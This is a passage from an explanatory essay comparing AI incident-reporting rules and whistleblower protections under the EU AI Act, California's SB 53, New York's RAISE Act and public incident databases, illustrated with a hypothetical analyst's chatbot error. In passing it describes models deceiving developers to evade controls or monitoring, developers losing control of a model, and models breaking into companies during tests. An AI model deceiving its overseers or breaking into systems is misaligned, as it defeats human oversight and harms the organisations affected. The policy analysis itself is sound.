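Politicians can also discourage companies from reporting failures. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, reports that in November leading Democrats demanded new restrictions on AI after Axios revealed internal safety alarms at frontier AI companies. New rules may be a sensible response, but an executive might also conclude that it is safer if employees don't put their concerns in writing.

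### What the law requires and whom it protects

The AI Act defines a *serious incident* as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. For systems it classes as high-risk, it sets reporting deadlines of two days for infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

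SB 53 lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

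If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to report instead of 15 days. The fourth category is unusual because it covers an event that hasn't yet hurt anyone. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

Read literally, neither California's SB 53 nor the AI Act's definition clearly covers a break-in that injures nobody. Anthropic found no deception in its four cases, so they would not fit SB 53's fourth category either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, comes closer to covering such break-ins. It asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, but the report goes to the AI Office, not the public.

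These duties fall on companies, while whistleblower laws protect individuals who make certain kinds of report. SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects a report only if the employee reasonably believes that the developer has violated the law or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report and update them monthly on their reports.

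SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't list outside safety organisations, so this protection would probably not have covered the OpenAI researchers even if they had warned METR or Redwood of a catastrophic risk. That may be why the House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire people who share safety information. A warning to executives, like the one before the Hugging Face break-in, could qualify for protection, but the law doesn't require the executives to agree with it.

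The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects workers who report breaches of many EU laws, now including the AI Act. It covers far more workplaces than SB 53, but it wouldn't normally help the analyst. A false market figure may be embarrassing and break her firm's contract with the client, but it is unlikely to breach any of those laws.

She would have a better claim if she had pasted the client's customer records into a public chatbot, because that could breach EU data-protection law. The firm might then have 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the data-protection authority, so it would need her to speak up quickly. The Directive could protect her from retaliation for reporting the upload, but her employer could still discipline her for the upload itself.

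| Law | Whom it covers | Does it protect a worker who admits misusing AI? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, incident reports | Companies that make high-risk systems or the most powerful general-purpose models | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers who report breaches of certain EU laws | Only if the misuse broke one of those laws, and then only for the act of reporting |
| SB 53, incident reports | Developers of the most powerful models | No |
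| SB 53, whistleblowers | Those developers' employees who handle critical safety risks | Not an ordinary worker |

None of these laws gives a worker who reports her own honest mistake immunity comparable to what Denmark gives air-traffic controllers. The analyst would have to rely on her firm's policy or general employment law for protection.

### What counts as an AI incident?

Public databases of AI failures also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts only actual harm as an incident, and its monitor finds incidents through reputable news media. The AIAAIC Repository includes events that could cause harm, but only if they become public.

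| Definition | The analyst corrects the false figure in a draft | The false figure misleads the client | A model breaks into a company during a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Almost certainly not | Only if serious harm follows |
| SB 53 | No | No | Only if it fits one of the four categories |
| AI Incident Database | Perhaps, as near harm | Perhaps, if it costs the client money | Probably |
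| OECD | No | Perhaps, if it costs the client money | Probably, if it damages property or breaks the law |
| AIAAIC | No, because it stays private | Only if it becomes public | Yes, once it is public |

The answers in the table are interpretations of the definitions, not official rulings. They show why nobody can add the sources together to get a total number of AI failures. A rise in one database's count could come from more failures, more news coverage or more people submitting reports. The AI Incident Database has a leaderboard that rewards people for submitting reports, usually about someone else's failures.

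Sidhu and colleagues consider it unsettled whether companies should report near misses. Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, because small failures can add up to serious harm that no single report reveals. This would mean more work for companies and for the authorities that have to read the reports. The firm in the example, whose staff corrected about 1,200 chatbot errors a month, would have to file about 14,400 reports a year, most of them about faults that suppliers already know about.

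As a compromise, regulators could require individual reports of serious harm and ask for near misses only as totals, broken down by tool and type of fault. Staff who fear blame may report fewer near misses, so regulators would need to check some totals against samples of finished work before comparing firms.

It is also unclear how much a first report should explain. On the European Commission's draft form, people briefly describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave the full explanation for later. The OECD's form collects more detail about causes from the start, and its categories include human error and overreliance on AI. These categories fit the analyst's case better, but someone who expects blame may hesitate to choose either. Sidhu and colleagues would let people mark each answer in a first report as known, estimated or unknown. The analyst could then report what she typed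 and what the chatbot answered without deciding whether the fault was hers.
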